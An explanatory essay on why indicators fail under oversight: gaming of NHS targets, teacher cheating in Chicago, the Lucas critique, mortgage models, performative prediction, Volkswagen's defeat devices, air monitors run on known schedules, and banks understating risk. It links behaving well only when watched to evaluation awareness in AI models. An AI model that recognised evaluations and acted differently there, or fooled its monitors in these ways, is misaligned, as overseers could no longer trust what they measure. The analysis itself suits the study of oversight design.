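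When an organisation reports that it has met its targets, Bevan and Hood point out, any of four things may be true:

- It is doing well in every respect.
- It is doing well where someone measures its performance and badly elsewhere.
- It has met the letter of the targets while defeating their purpose, as with the 48-hour appointments.
- It has missed the targets and manipulated the data.

*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, a BMJ article, concludes that neither the government nor the public can tell which of four states the system is in. In control theory terms, all four states produce the same output, so more reports of the same kind will not distinguish them.

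Bevan and Hood also worry that gaming spreads. They expect it from managers who broadly share the government's aims but will play the system given reason and opportunity, not from those who simply try their best. But the honest managers may see that they are losing out to those who game, and start gaming too.

Evidence from outside the target system suggests that much of the improvement was real. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared English and Scottish hospitals and found that the targets reduced waiting times. They found no sign that English hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health. Their data covered only recorded care, so the findings don't contradict what happened in Bristol, but they show that targets can achieve a large gain without equally large damage elsewhere.

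### Altered answers in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago began to hold back pupils with low test scores and to put schools on probation if too few of their pupils reached the national norm. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) estimated how common cheating was in the city's schools. They examined pupils' answers to individual test questions from before and after the change for signs that teachers or administrators had altered answer sheets or given pupils the answers.

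Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped in one year and then gained little or fell back in the next, since pupils should keep most of what they have learned. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as an identical run of answers from many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign could have an innocent explanation, but in honest classrooms the two should be mostly unrelated, so they estimated the amount of cheating from how often the signs appeared together.

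They concluded that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year and responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The true figure may be higher, because a teacher who carefully changed a few answers would leave neither sign.

Jacob and Levitt report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) that a retest supported the method. In spring 2002 the school system retested more than 100 classrooms. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged as likely cheaters. Classes with equally impressive gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, as did classes chosen at random.

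Unlike the total scores, the individual answers could distinguish a cheating teacher from an excellent one, because the teachers who altered answers had not made their changes fit what pupils of that ability would normally write. A more sophisticated cheat could have made them fit, just as an attacker can send a power grid's operator a consistent set of false readings.

In one respect, the Chicago evidence is less alarming than Campbell's law might suggest. Even with jobs and schools at stake, Jacob and Levitt's minimum estimate of cheating, 4–5% of classrooms, is consistent with honest scores in the great majority of classrooms. But a parent or official who looked only at the classes with the biggest gains would have encountered cheating at a far higher rate.

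### When gaming does less harm

Gaming does not always destroy information. Frankel and Kartik contrast their model with the type that Michael Spence introduced in 1973, in which higher-quality people can raise the indicator more easily. If abler students gain qualifications more easily, each level of ability can lead to a different level of qualification, and an employer who understands the pattern can work out each student's ability exactly. The students may all have wasted effort on outdoing one another, but giving qualifications less weight would not make the employer's estimates more accurate.

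The same is true in Frankel and Kartik's model if everyone has the same ability to game. But the problem can return if the indicator has a maximum. If many students reach the highest possible mark, the employer cannot tell the best from the very good.

An overseer therefore needs to ask who is best at gaming the indicator. A test becomes less informative when only some good students can afford expensive tutoring, but preparation that comes more easily to better students may do no harm.

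John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, look for a common mechanism behind Campbell's law, Goodhart's law and similar cases in biology. They argue that rewarding an imperfect measure always creates pressure to make it less accurate, but that the failure is often only partial because other forces limit it. Peacocks' tails are a possible example. Peahens may at first have preferred large tails because they indicated a healthy male, and the preference then made tails grow until the harm to survival outweighed the advantage in mating.

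In the University of Bonn interview, Braganza, a co-author of the paper, gives competition between firms as another such force. A company that relies on bad internal indicators until its products are useless will lose its customers, and its managers know this. Police forces and public hospitals face less of this pressure, which may be why so many of the best-known cases come from the public sector. Competition protects companies only partly, because profit is also an imperfect measure of whether a firm does people any good.

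Overseers can also combine several indicators that cover different parts of the goal, so that neglect of any one part shows up in at least one indicator. A target for follow-up appointments at the Bristol Eye Hospital would have made the cancelled appointments visible. But staff may then neglect something else, and the overseer has to add another indicator. Braganza calls this cycle the "proxy treadmill". Each added indicator takes time to record and check. Braganza's father, who worked in a hospital for many years, watched the share of administrative staff grow while doctors spent more of their day on paperwork and less with patients.

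## The Lucas critique: relations that change when policy relies on them

An indicator can become misleading even if nobody tries to improve its reading. Overseers often use a relationship found in past data to infer something they cannot see from something they can. That relationship may hold only under the policy in force when the data were collected, so a new policy can change it while every published figure stays accurate.

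Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this argument about the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. Economists now call it the Lucas critique. Such a model has the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) lists outside influences such as tax rates, and ε(t) stands for random shocks. The numbers in θ describe how people behave, for example how much of an extra dollar of income they spend, and economists estimated them from past data. To evaluate a policy, they put the future values of x under that policy into the equation, kept θ fixed, and computed what would happen.

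Lucas objected that θ depends on the policy. A household decides how much to save based partly on the income and taxes it expects. If the government changes its rule for setting taxes, the household's expectations change, and so does its saving. Anyone who keeps θ fixed assumes that people ignore the new policy when they form their expectations.

### Unemployment and inflation

Suppose that unemployment u follows

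u = u* − α(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and u* is the unemployment rate when they expected correctly. Inflation above πᵉ lowers unemployment because firms see their own prices rise and mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for their products.

Let u* be 5% and α be 0.5. The central bank keeps inflation close to 2%, and everyone expects 2%. Unemployment is then 5.5% in a year with 1% inflation and 4.5% in a year with 3%. A statistician who plots these figures finds a line that fits perfectly:

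u = 6 − 0.5π

An official who receives the inflation figures before the unemployment figures could use this line to infer unemployment, and would be right every year.

Now policy changes and holds inflation at 6%. The line implies 3% unemployment. This is correct at first, because people still expect 2% inflation and 5 − 0.5 × (6 − 2) is 3, so the first reading would strengthen the official's trust in the line. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, and the official's estimate is two points too low.

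More data from the earlier period would not have helped, because expected inflation stayed at 2% throughout and the data could not show what happens when it changes. An economy in which unemployment depended on inflation alone would have produced the same figures. The official could not tell the two economies apart, just as an observer of an unobservable plant cannot tell some of its states apart from its output.

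After some years with inflation close to 6%, a new estimate would give u = 8 − 0.5π. The slope is the same and the intercept has moved. Lucas showed that the slope can change as well. In his model, suppliers see the price in their own market but not the general price level, and their response to a surprise is proportional to

τ²/(σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, the fraction is 1/2. If policy becomes more erratic and σ² rises to three times τ², the fraction falls to 1/4. Suppliers respond half as strongly because a high price now tells them less about demand for their own goods.

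Campbell's law applies only when somebody gains from a better figure. In this case, nobody needs to cheat or even know that the official's line exists. Employers and workers are only planning for the prices they expect to pay, and an audit of the statistics would find nothing wrong. A survey of expected inflation would help the official, because the original equation holds under both policies. If the survey showed that people expected 6%, the official would correctly infer 5% unemployment.

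### Good forecasts and bad policy advice

Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods. Forecasters often re-estimated their equations, mostly ignored data from before 1947, and shifted an equation's intercept when its recent errors all had the same sign. These practices let them track a slowly drifting θ but did not show them how θ would respond to a new policy, so a good forecasting record was no evidence that a model could compare policies.

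Lucas used an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment, to show how large the mistake could be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by assuming each one was permanent, but governments often intend them to be temporary so that firms buy equipment sooner.

Lucas's figures are 14% a year for the cost of funds and 15% for depreciation. At those rates, a firm that buys a $100 machine without a credit pays $114 including financing and has a machine worth $85 a year later, so a year's use costs $29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the purchase price to $90, but also lowers the used machine's value to $76.50, because anyone can buy a new one at a discount. A year's use then costs $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

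Suppose instead that the credit lasts one year at a time and then disappears for five years on average. While it is available, the firm pays $102.60 including financing and expects the machine to be worth the full $85 afterwards, so a year's use costs $17.60. While it is absent, there is a one-in-five chance that it will return next year and reduce the machine's value, which raises the cost to $30.70. Introducing the credit therefore cuts the cost by $13.10. In Lucas's model, this cut and its effect on investment are both about 4.5 times as large as with a permanent credit, and in his most extreme case the factor is about 7. The model is simple and assumes that firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas thought that a more realistic delay would make the ratio somewhat smaller.

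### Mortgage models that stopped working

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, found evidence of a similar shift in American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with a poor credit history. They distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information that an outsider cannot verify, such as a loan officer's suspicion that an applicant is about to lose their job or that an appraiser has overstated the value of the house.

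A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to gather soft information. Securitisation weakens that reason because the lender sells the loan to investors, who see only the hard information and pay the same price for loans to any two borrowers who look alike on paper. Lenders then stop gathering soft information, and at a given credit score they approve more people whom a careful lender would have turned away. Borrowers with that score can therefore default more often than they used to, even if the score accurately summarises the hard information.

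The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Over the same period, the interest rates on these loans came to depend much more on hard information. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained 3% of the variation in these rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006.

Rajan and colleagues had data on about 2.9 million securitised subprime loans. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, to loans from 1997–2000, using the credit score, the interest rate and other recorded features. They then used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years:

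| Year of loan | Actual defaults | Predicted defaults | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 25.5 |

The model predicted fewer defaults among the 2006 loans than among the 2001 loans, although the actual default rate had doubled. Average credit scores had risen from 611 to 636 between those years.

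Falling house prices caused part of the error. To find out how much, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year to all earlier loans, and then added the change in house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known. Refitting alone cut the error for 2006 loans from 25.5 points to 15.1, and adding house prices cut it further, to 6.1. For loans from 2001–2004, house prices made little difference.

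The pattern of the remaining errors fits their explanation. Soft information matters most when borrowers provide little documentation, and for 2006 loans the refitted model was off by 20.1 points for these borrowers and 9.8 for fully documented ones. When Rajan and colleagues repeated the test within the period of low securitisation, the error was less than one point. They also considered whether borrowers had inflated their credit scores before applying. If they had, scores should have dropped soon after the loan, especially among low scorers, where the model did worst, but such drops were more common among high scorers.

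Other researchers doubt that securitisation was the main cause. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on American mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016. They trained a model on each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in every other year. The models were often very inaccurate, even for loans made after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Random forests, a more flexible machine-learning method, also failed. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how borrowers' recorded features relate to later events, such as job losses and falling house prices.

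*Securitization and Mortgage Default* (Elul, 2015) found in its baseline estimates that privately securitised subprime loans defaulted less often than similar loans that lenders had kept. This is weaker evidence against Rajan and colleagues than it seems. In their model, lenders decide how carefully to screen an applicant before they know whether they will sell the loan, so heavy securitisation also lowers the quality of the loans they keep. It is well established that the default models failed, but still uncertain how much of that failure came from lost soft information. Either way, capital rules that rely on such models, including banks' own models, may understate risk.

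### Borrowers who respond to the model

Borrowers may also change their behaviour because they know how lenders will score them. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, analyse a lender who estimates the probability of repayment as F(a + bx), where x is a feature of the borrower and F converts the score a + bx into a probability. The lender estimates a and b from past borrowers, who had no reason to manipulate x. New borrowers can raise their reported x at a cost and do so to get a lower interest rate. If the lender then re-estimates the model, a, b or both will be lower than before, unless x never predicted repayment.

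Frankel and Kartik's model of gaming implied that an overseer should usually put less weight on an indicator that people can manipulate. Gamba and Hennessy find an exception when each borrower can either raise the indicator x by a fixed amount or leave it alone. If x is a strong predictor, the lender may do best to give it more weight, so that every borrower raises it by the same amount, which the lender can then subtract. This strategy has no such advantage when borrowers can choose how much to manipulate x and each further increase costs more than the last.

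### Models that are retrained on their own effects

A lender's prediction can also be self-fulfilling, because a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that influence what they predict. When a model's accuracy declines, people usually retrain it on newer data, and the researchers examine where repeated retraining leads.

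Let θ now stand for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model fits D(θ) better, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest average error when each model is judged on its own resulting data.

Their example of a biased coin works equally well with a bank. Suppose 70% of a risky group of borrowers and 30% of a safe group would default at ordinary interest rates. The bank predicts a default rate of 50% + θ for the risky group and 50% − θ for the safe group, and sets interest rates accordingly. These interest rates raise the default rate in the risky group by a fifth of θ and lower it in the safe group by the same amount.

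The bank starts with the correct prediction of 70% for the risky group, so θ is 20 points. Higher interest rates push actual defaults to 74%. The bank retrains and predicts 74%, and defaults rise to 74.8%. Further rounds bring both the prediction and the default rate to 75%, where the model is stable and its average squared error is 0.1875.

The optimal model predicts 83% for the risky group, although only 77% default. Its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183. The exaggerated prediction pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict and reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. The model is optimal only in terms of the bank's forecasting error, and more of the risky borrowers default under it than under the stable model.

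A regulator who used the stable model to judge how risky these borrowers are would get the wrong answer, even though the model's predictions match the results exactly. The bank's own interest rates account for 5 points of the 75% default rate. The regulator couldn't learn this from any amount of data from the stable model, but could learn it from the earlier rounds. When the prediction rose by 4 points, from 70% to 74%, defaults rose by 0.8 points, so each point of prediction adds 0.2 points of defaults. Subtracting a fifth of the initial θ, or 4 points, from 74% gives the original 70%.

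Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if small changes to the model cause only small enough changes in the data, and if the measure of error is smooth and curves steeply enough around its minimum. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a route that becomes congested because an app predicted it would be the fastest, and notes that the model in use is not optimal while the cycle of retraining continues. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an earlier survey, describes a related result that retraining a generative model on its own output converges if generated material makes up a small enough part of the training data.

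Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask what a model's record with one group implies about a wider population. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population contradicts them, as may happen when an app's existing users follow its advice and people who have not yet joined do the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how wrong the model can then be, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They also show that retraining on the distorted sample can sometimes tighten these limits.

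### How much relationships really shift

Many economists responded to Lucas with structural models, which derive behaviour under each policy from people's preferences and firms' technology, because policy is less likely to alter these. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* takes a less drastic approach, keeping an existing model but letting expectations respond to the policy under study. In the inflation example, this means setting πᵉ to 6% when simulating 6% inflation, which gives the correct long-run unemployment rate of 5%. It would give the wrong answer for the first year, when people still expected 2%, so the method's accuracy depends on how well it models the way expectations form.

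In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman cites an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the structural approach Lucas recommended with Thomas Sargent is itself open to the Lucas critique. An economist who compares two policy rules usually assumes that people expect the current rule to last forever. But if governments can change the rule, people will already allow for that possibility in their present behaviour. Grossman's answer is to model how policymakers choose as well.

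Christopher Sims argued in 1982 that lasting changes of policy rule are rare. He thought most decisions fall within a pattern that people already expect, so models estimated from past data remain useful for analyzing them. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reported in 1995 that they had searched the literature extensively and found almost no evidence that the critique mattered in practice. But in 2001 Jesper Lindé simulated economies in which the critique was true by design, and showed that a common test often fails to detect it in samples as short as those economists usually have. Failing to find a shift is therefore only weak evidence that a relationship is stable.

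Data from varied conditions can make models more robust, though not reliably. When Kiefer and Mayock trained their mortgage models on loans from a mix of good and bad years, the logistic regressions generally became more stable, but the random forests hardly improved.

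## Falsified readings and behaviour tailored to the test

The relationships that Lucas studied can shift without anyone meaning to mislead. A party that does want to mislead its overseer can alter the record of its actions, as the staff at Berkshire Power did. Or it can leave the instruments alone and behave well only while they are running.

Suppose the plant leaks 3 tonnes of pollutant a day into a pond, and an inspector reads the meter on the leak every sixth day. An operator with access to the meter can make it show zero. Without access, an operator who knows the inspection dates can still shut the leaking valve on those days. The meter then correctly shows zero at every visit, while the plant leaks 15 tonnes between visits.

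Falsifying a reading therefore requires access to the instrument or the record, while tailoring behaviour requires only a way to recognise when someone is watching. In AI models, researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Falsifying a reading and changing behaviour for the test also leave different traces. A falsified reading differs from any untampered measurement of the same thing at the same time, so a second meter on the leak would expose it. If the operator had instead shut the valve for the inspection, the two meters would match. To catch that operator, the inspector needs a reading from a day when the operator expected none, or a measurement of something that accumulates between visits. The pond's level would work, since the pond would hold 15 tonnes more at each visit.

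Managers can also combine the two methods. At Berkshire, staff falsified the readings on ordinary days and stopped for the annual test.

### Cars that recognised the laboratory

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. In the standard test, the car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The schedule is public, so manufacturers can work out what the car's sensors will register during a test.

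The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road instead. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them over five Californian routes, which included highways, city streets and hills. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times that amount.

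The two dirtiest cars passed the official test at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. One emitted about half the limit and the other just over a third. Cold engines could not explain the higher emissions on the road, because the road tests began with warm engines, which usually pollute less. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the second car averaged six times the limit, but it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady highway speed.

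Thompson and colleagues did not name the makes of the three cars and warned against generalising from them. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two dirtiest as Volkswagens.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* of six current or former Volkswagen employees describes how prosecutors believe the scheme worked. Engineers realised they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the new American emission limits and attract enough buyers. They designed software that recognised the published speed schedules used in the tests, ran the emission controls properly during a test and cut them back at other times. In the larger engines, this saved some of the urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, so the cars could have a smaller urea tank, more boot space and longer intervals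 between services.

In 2012 parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that those cars had stayed in test mode on the road because the software had failed to recognise normal driving, and that this put too much stress on the exhaust system. According to the indictment, the engineers then had the cars start in road mode and added a check for steering wheel movement, since nobody steers a car on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during routine maintenance.

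The road tests showed regulators that something was wrong but did not reveal the cause. Prosecutors allege that for more than a year Volkswagen staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults, while the regulators ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. The regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee ignored management's instructions and told Californian officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer. A Volkswagen executive formally admitted the cheating on 3 September.

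The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 affected vehicles. The EPA found that the smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the limit and the larger ones up to nine times. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*, Volkswagen admitted three felonies and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. It also agreed to pay $1.5 billion in civil penalties and related claims. The EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists a separate 2016 settlement of up to $14.7 billion over the cars with smaller engines.

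### Air monitors that run one day in six

Tailored behaviour can also involve a whole county. The EPA uses monitors to judge whether counties meet its standards for particles in the air. Many run only every sixth day because daily operation costs about twice as much, and the EPA publishes the schedule before each year begins. If a county fails, its factories face stricter controls and the area may lose approval for most highway projects.

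Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate particle pollution on the other five days. A NASA satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning, and its instruments estimate the particles in each 10-kilometre square from their effect on sunlight. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. A six-day cycle moves through every day of the week, so differences between days of the week should cancel out.

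Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such gap around monitors that ran every day. When sites in the EPA's network closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared, although the monitoring calendar stayed the same. Pollution rose on the days when the old monitor would have run and barely changed on the others. This suggests that people had been suppressing pollution on monitored days without moving it to other days.

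The gap was much larger than average when a county was at risk of failing. It exceeded 7% after a month in which fine-particle levels were above the annual standard, and Zou found no gap when levels were far below it.

Factories are unlikely to have coordinated this on their own, since they rarely see recent monitor results. Local governments do see them, and can issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that these warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on monitored days. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so although it shows that some officials responded to the monitoring schedule, it doesn't show how much of the gap they caused. Each warning may also have been good advice on the day it was issued.

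The EPA's Office of Inspector General later estimated, in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on days when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off. Zou's estimate for that schedule was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance, so the size of the gap there remains uncertain.

The watchdog also found about 4% more pollution when daily monitors were off. No monitoring schedule explains this gap, but the agencies that run the monitors could be switching them off when they expect bad air. The statistics do not establish misconduct at any particular site. Of the sites where air was worse when monitors were off, 18% would go from meeting the standard to failing it if regulators took the gap into account.

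The EPA agreed to screen sites against other pollution measurements, and to restrict the calendar to state, local and tribal agencies and their laboratories. The restriction should make it harder for factories to time their emissions, but local agencies will still have the calendar, and Zou found that their warnings follow it. Random inspection dates, or automated monitors like those China has introduced, would reduce local control over the measurements.

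### Banks that calculate their own risk

A bank that reports its own risk has the access needed to falsify the record, and it often has legitimate choices about how to calculate the figure. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the bank's capital requirement.

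German supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimates and others for which it reported estimates that did not affect capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the two groups at 45 banks from 2008 to 2012:

| Did the estimate affect capital? | Average reported probability of default | Actual default rate, range over the five years |
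|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.8% | 2.1–3.0% |
| No | 2.6% | 1.9–2.6% |

The banks underestimated the probability of default only on loans where a low estimate saved them capital. The financial crisis cannot easily explain this, because the other loans went through it too. Differences between borrowers cannot easily explain it either, because when two banks lent to the same firm in the same year, the reported probability was 22–29% lower if it affected the bank's capital.

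Under the formula that converts default probabilities into capital requirements, a small reduction in the probability lowers the requirement most when the probability is already low, which is also where the estimates were furthest off. For the quarter of loans with the lowest reported risk, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or about 76%.

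The banks seem to have had a better idea of the risk than their reports showed. They charged higher interest on the loans with understated probabilities, although Behn and colleagues could calculate interest rates for only a small part of the sample. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower probabilities for the same firm, as one would expect if they were trying to save capital.

But there is little sign that anyone rewrote existing estimates. When a loan moved to the model-based rules, its reported probability of default did not change significantly. The underestimates were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues suggest that bank staff had less reason to record unfavourable soft information once it would raise the capital requirement. They stress that their paper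 is not about outright fraud. An auditor who looked for altered figures might find none, even though the reports understated the risk.

Similar incentives affect banks' reports on their trading. Each bank estimates its value-at-risk, here the daily loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate estimate about 0.63 times per quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013 and found an average of 0.54. This is close to 0.63 only because the estimates were too cautious in calm years (0.09 in 2002–2006 and 0.15 after 2009) and far too low during the crisis (1.52 in 2007–2009).

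The crisis surprised many honest forecasters, so those figures alone do not prove that banks underreported risk on purpose. The stronger evidence comes from the timing of each bank's capital shortages. If a bank reports its risk honestly, its breaches should be equally frequent regardless of its capital or how risky its trades are. But after Begley and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between banks and shocks that affected all of them, a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity was followed by 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter.

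Regulators compare the estimates with actual losses. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital requirement. Because this penalty comes late, a bank short of capital may prefer to save some now and risk a higher requirement later. A bank that has already crossed the threshold also has less to lose from further breaches. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some of them may have had worse models, but one extra past breach is unlikely to indicate a model that much worse.

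### A test that allows for falsification

A regulator who expects falsification can design a test to account for it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) derives the best test for a pass-or-fail decision when the tested party can secretly change the test's input, at some cost. "Falsification" here includes Volkswagen's software as well as altered records. In the best test, the regulator sets a stricter standard than the true one and deliberately passes some parties that do not comply.

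Suppose the legal limit on a car's emissions is 10 units. A clean car emits 8 and a dirty one 12. Approval is worth $100 million to the manufacturer, and hiding each unit of emissions during the test costs it $5 million. If the regulator passes every car that shows 10 units or less, the maker of the dirty car spends $10 million to hide 2 units. Both cars then pass, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

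The regulator can remove the reason to cheat by lowering the chance of passing gradually. Let a car pass for certain at an operating limit L, and let its chance fall by 5 percentage points for each unit above L:

chance of passing = 1 − 0.05 × (reading − L)

Hiding one unit now costs $5 million and raises the chance of winning $100 million by 5 percentage points, which is also worth $5 million, so the maker gains nothing by hiding it. If L is 8, the clean car always passes and the dirty car passes 80% of the time without cheating.

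A stricter operating limit does much better. If L is 0, an honest reading of 12 passes only 40% of the time. An honest reading of 8 would pass 60% of the time, but the clean car's maker can pay $40 million to hide all 8 units and pass for certain. It expects to end up with $60 million either way, so it is willing to falsify. The dirty car's maker would have to pay $60 million to hide all 12 units, leaving it with the same $40 million it expects from an honest reading. By slightly adjusting the chances of passing, the regulator can make the clean car's maker prefer to falsify and the dirty car's maker prefer not to.

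| Test | Clean car passes | Dirty car passes | Clean car's maker spends on falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every reading up to 10 | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
| Gradual test, L = 8 | 100% | 80% | Nothing |
| Gradual test, L = 0 | 100% | 40% | $40 million |

Rejecting every honest reading of 12 would be a mistake, because the maker of the dirty car would then pay $60 million to win approval worth $100 million, and the dirty car would always pass.

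Under the better test, a compliant manufacturer has to falsify too, spending $40 million to get a car approved that deserved approval anyway. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best test in their model must lead some compliant parties to do this. To prevent it, the regulator would have to set the operating limit where clean cars could meet it honestly, and dirty cars could then imitate them more cheaply.

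Frankel and Kartik's overseer had trouble because some people were better at gaming than others. In this example, both manufacturers face the same known cost, and the trouble arises because a dirty car can be made to give the same reading as a clean one.

The result depends on how much falsification costs. At $10 million a unit, the regulator could pass only cars that show 2 units or less. The clean car's maker would pay $60 million to hide 6 units, but the dirty car's maker would have to spend $100 million, which is all that approval is worth. All clean cars would therefore pass and all dirty ones would fail. When falsification is cheap, the regulator may have to reject some clean cars as well to avoid passing the dirtiest cars.

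This design would be hard to use as it stands. The regulator has to know what falsification costs, and would have to explain to the public why it approved dirty cars by lottery. The cost of falsification may also include the fine for cheating, and a regulator can hardly fine clean manufacturers for doing what its own test encourages.

If falsification costs nothing, the regulator learns something useful only if it can detect the falsification. Volkswagen was probably close to this case. Once the engineers had written the software, showing a lower reading in the laboratory cost little, and the two cars in the West Virginia study already passed the laboratory test by a wide margin. A somewhat stricter laboratory limit would probably not have stopped the cheating. In September 2015, a week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices, the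 legal term for such software, to its checks on new cars.

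## Voluntary disclosure and what silence reveals

A firm that can withhold a bad test result has no need to falsify it. How well this protects the firm depends on how its audience interprets the silence. In 1981 two economists argued that silence should protect almost nobody, because a sceptical audience will treat it as a sign of bad news.

### Why only the worst firm should stay silent

Suppose that the quality of firms' products is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each firm knows its own quality and can prove it. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If they assume that silent firms are average, they pay 0.5 for a silent firm's product, so every firm with quality above 0.5 gains by disclosing. The remaining silent firms range in quality from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. Once buyers realise this, they pay only 0.25, and the firms between 0.25 and 0.5 disclose too. The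 price of a silent firm's product then falls to 0.125, then to about 0.06, and so on.

This process, called unraveling, stops only at zero. If all firms below some level t were silent, they would average t/2, and a firm just below t could get almost twice as much by disclosing.

Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would earn more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, so the result doesn't depend on competition or reputation.

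Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a model that also covers a regulated firm choosing which data to show its regulator. The regulator adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything. On this argument, a law that requires disclosure adds little if lying is already illegal.

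The argument relies on several premises:

- The audience can verify whatever the firm discloses.
- Disclosure costs the firm little or nothing.
- The audience knows that the firm has the evidence.
- The audience draws the right conclusion from silence.

It also assumes that the firm knows what its audience wants to see. Silence can protect a firm when any of these assumptions is false.

### Claims that nobody can check

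A doctor can prove where they trained, but not that they are the best doctor in the city. A patient learns nothing from a doctor's silence about something the doctor cannot prove. Grossman shows that a warranty can sometimes replace proof, provided buyers can at least observe when a product fails.

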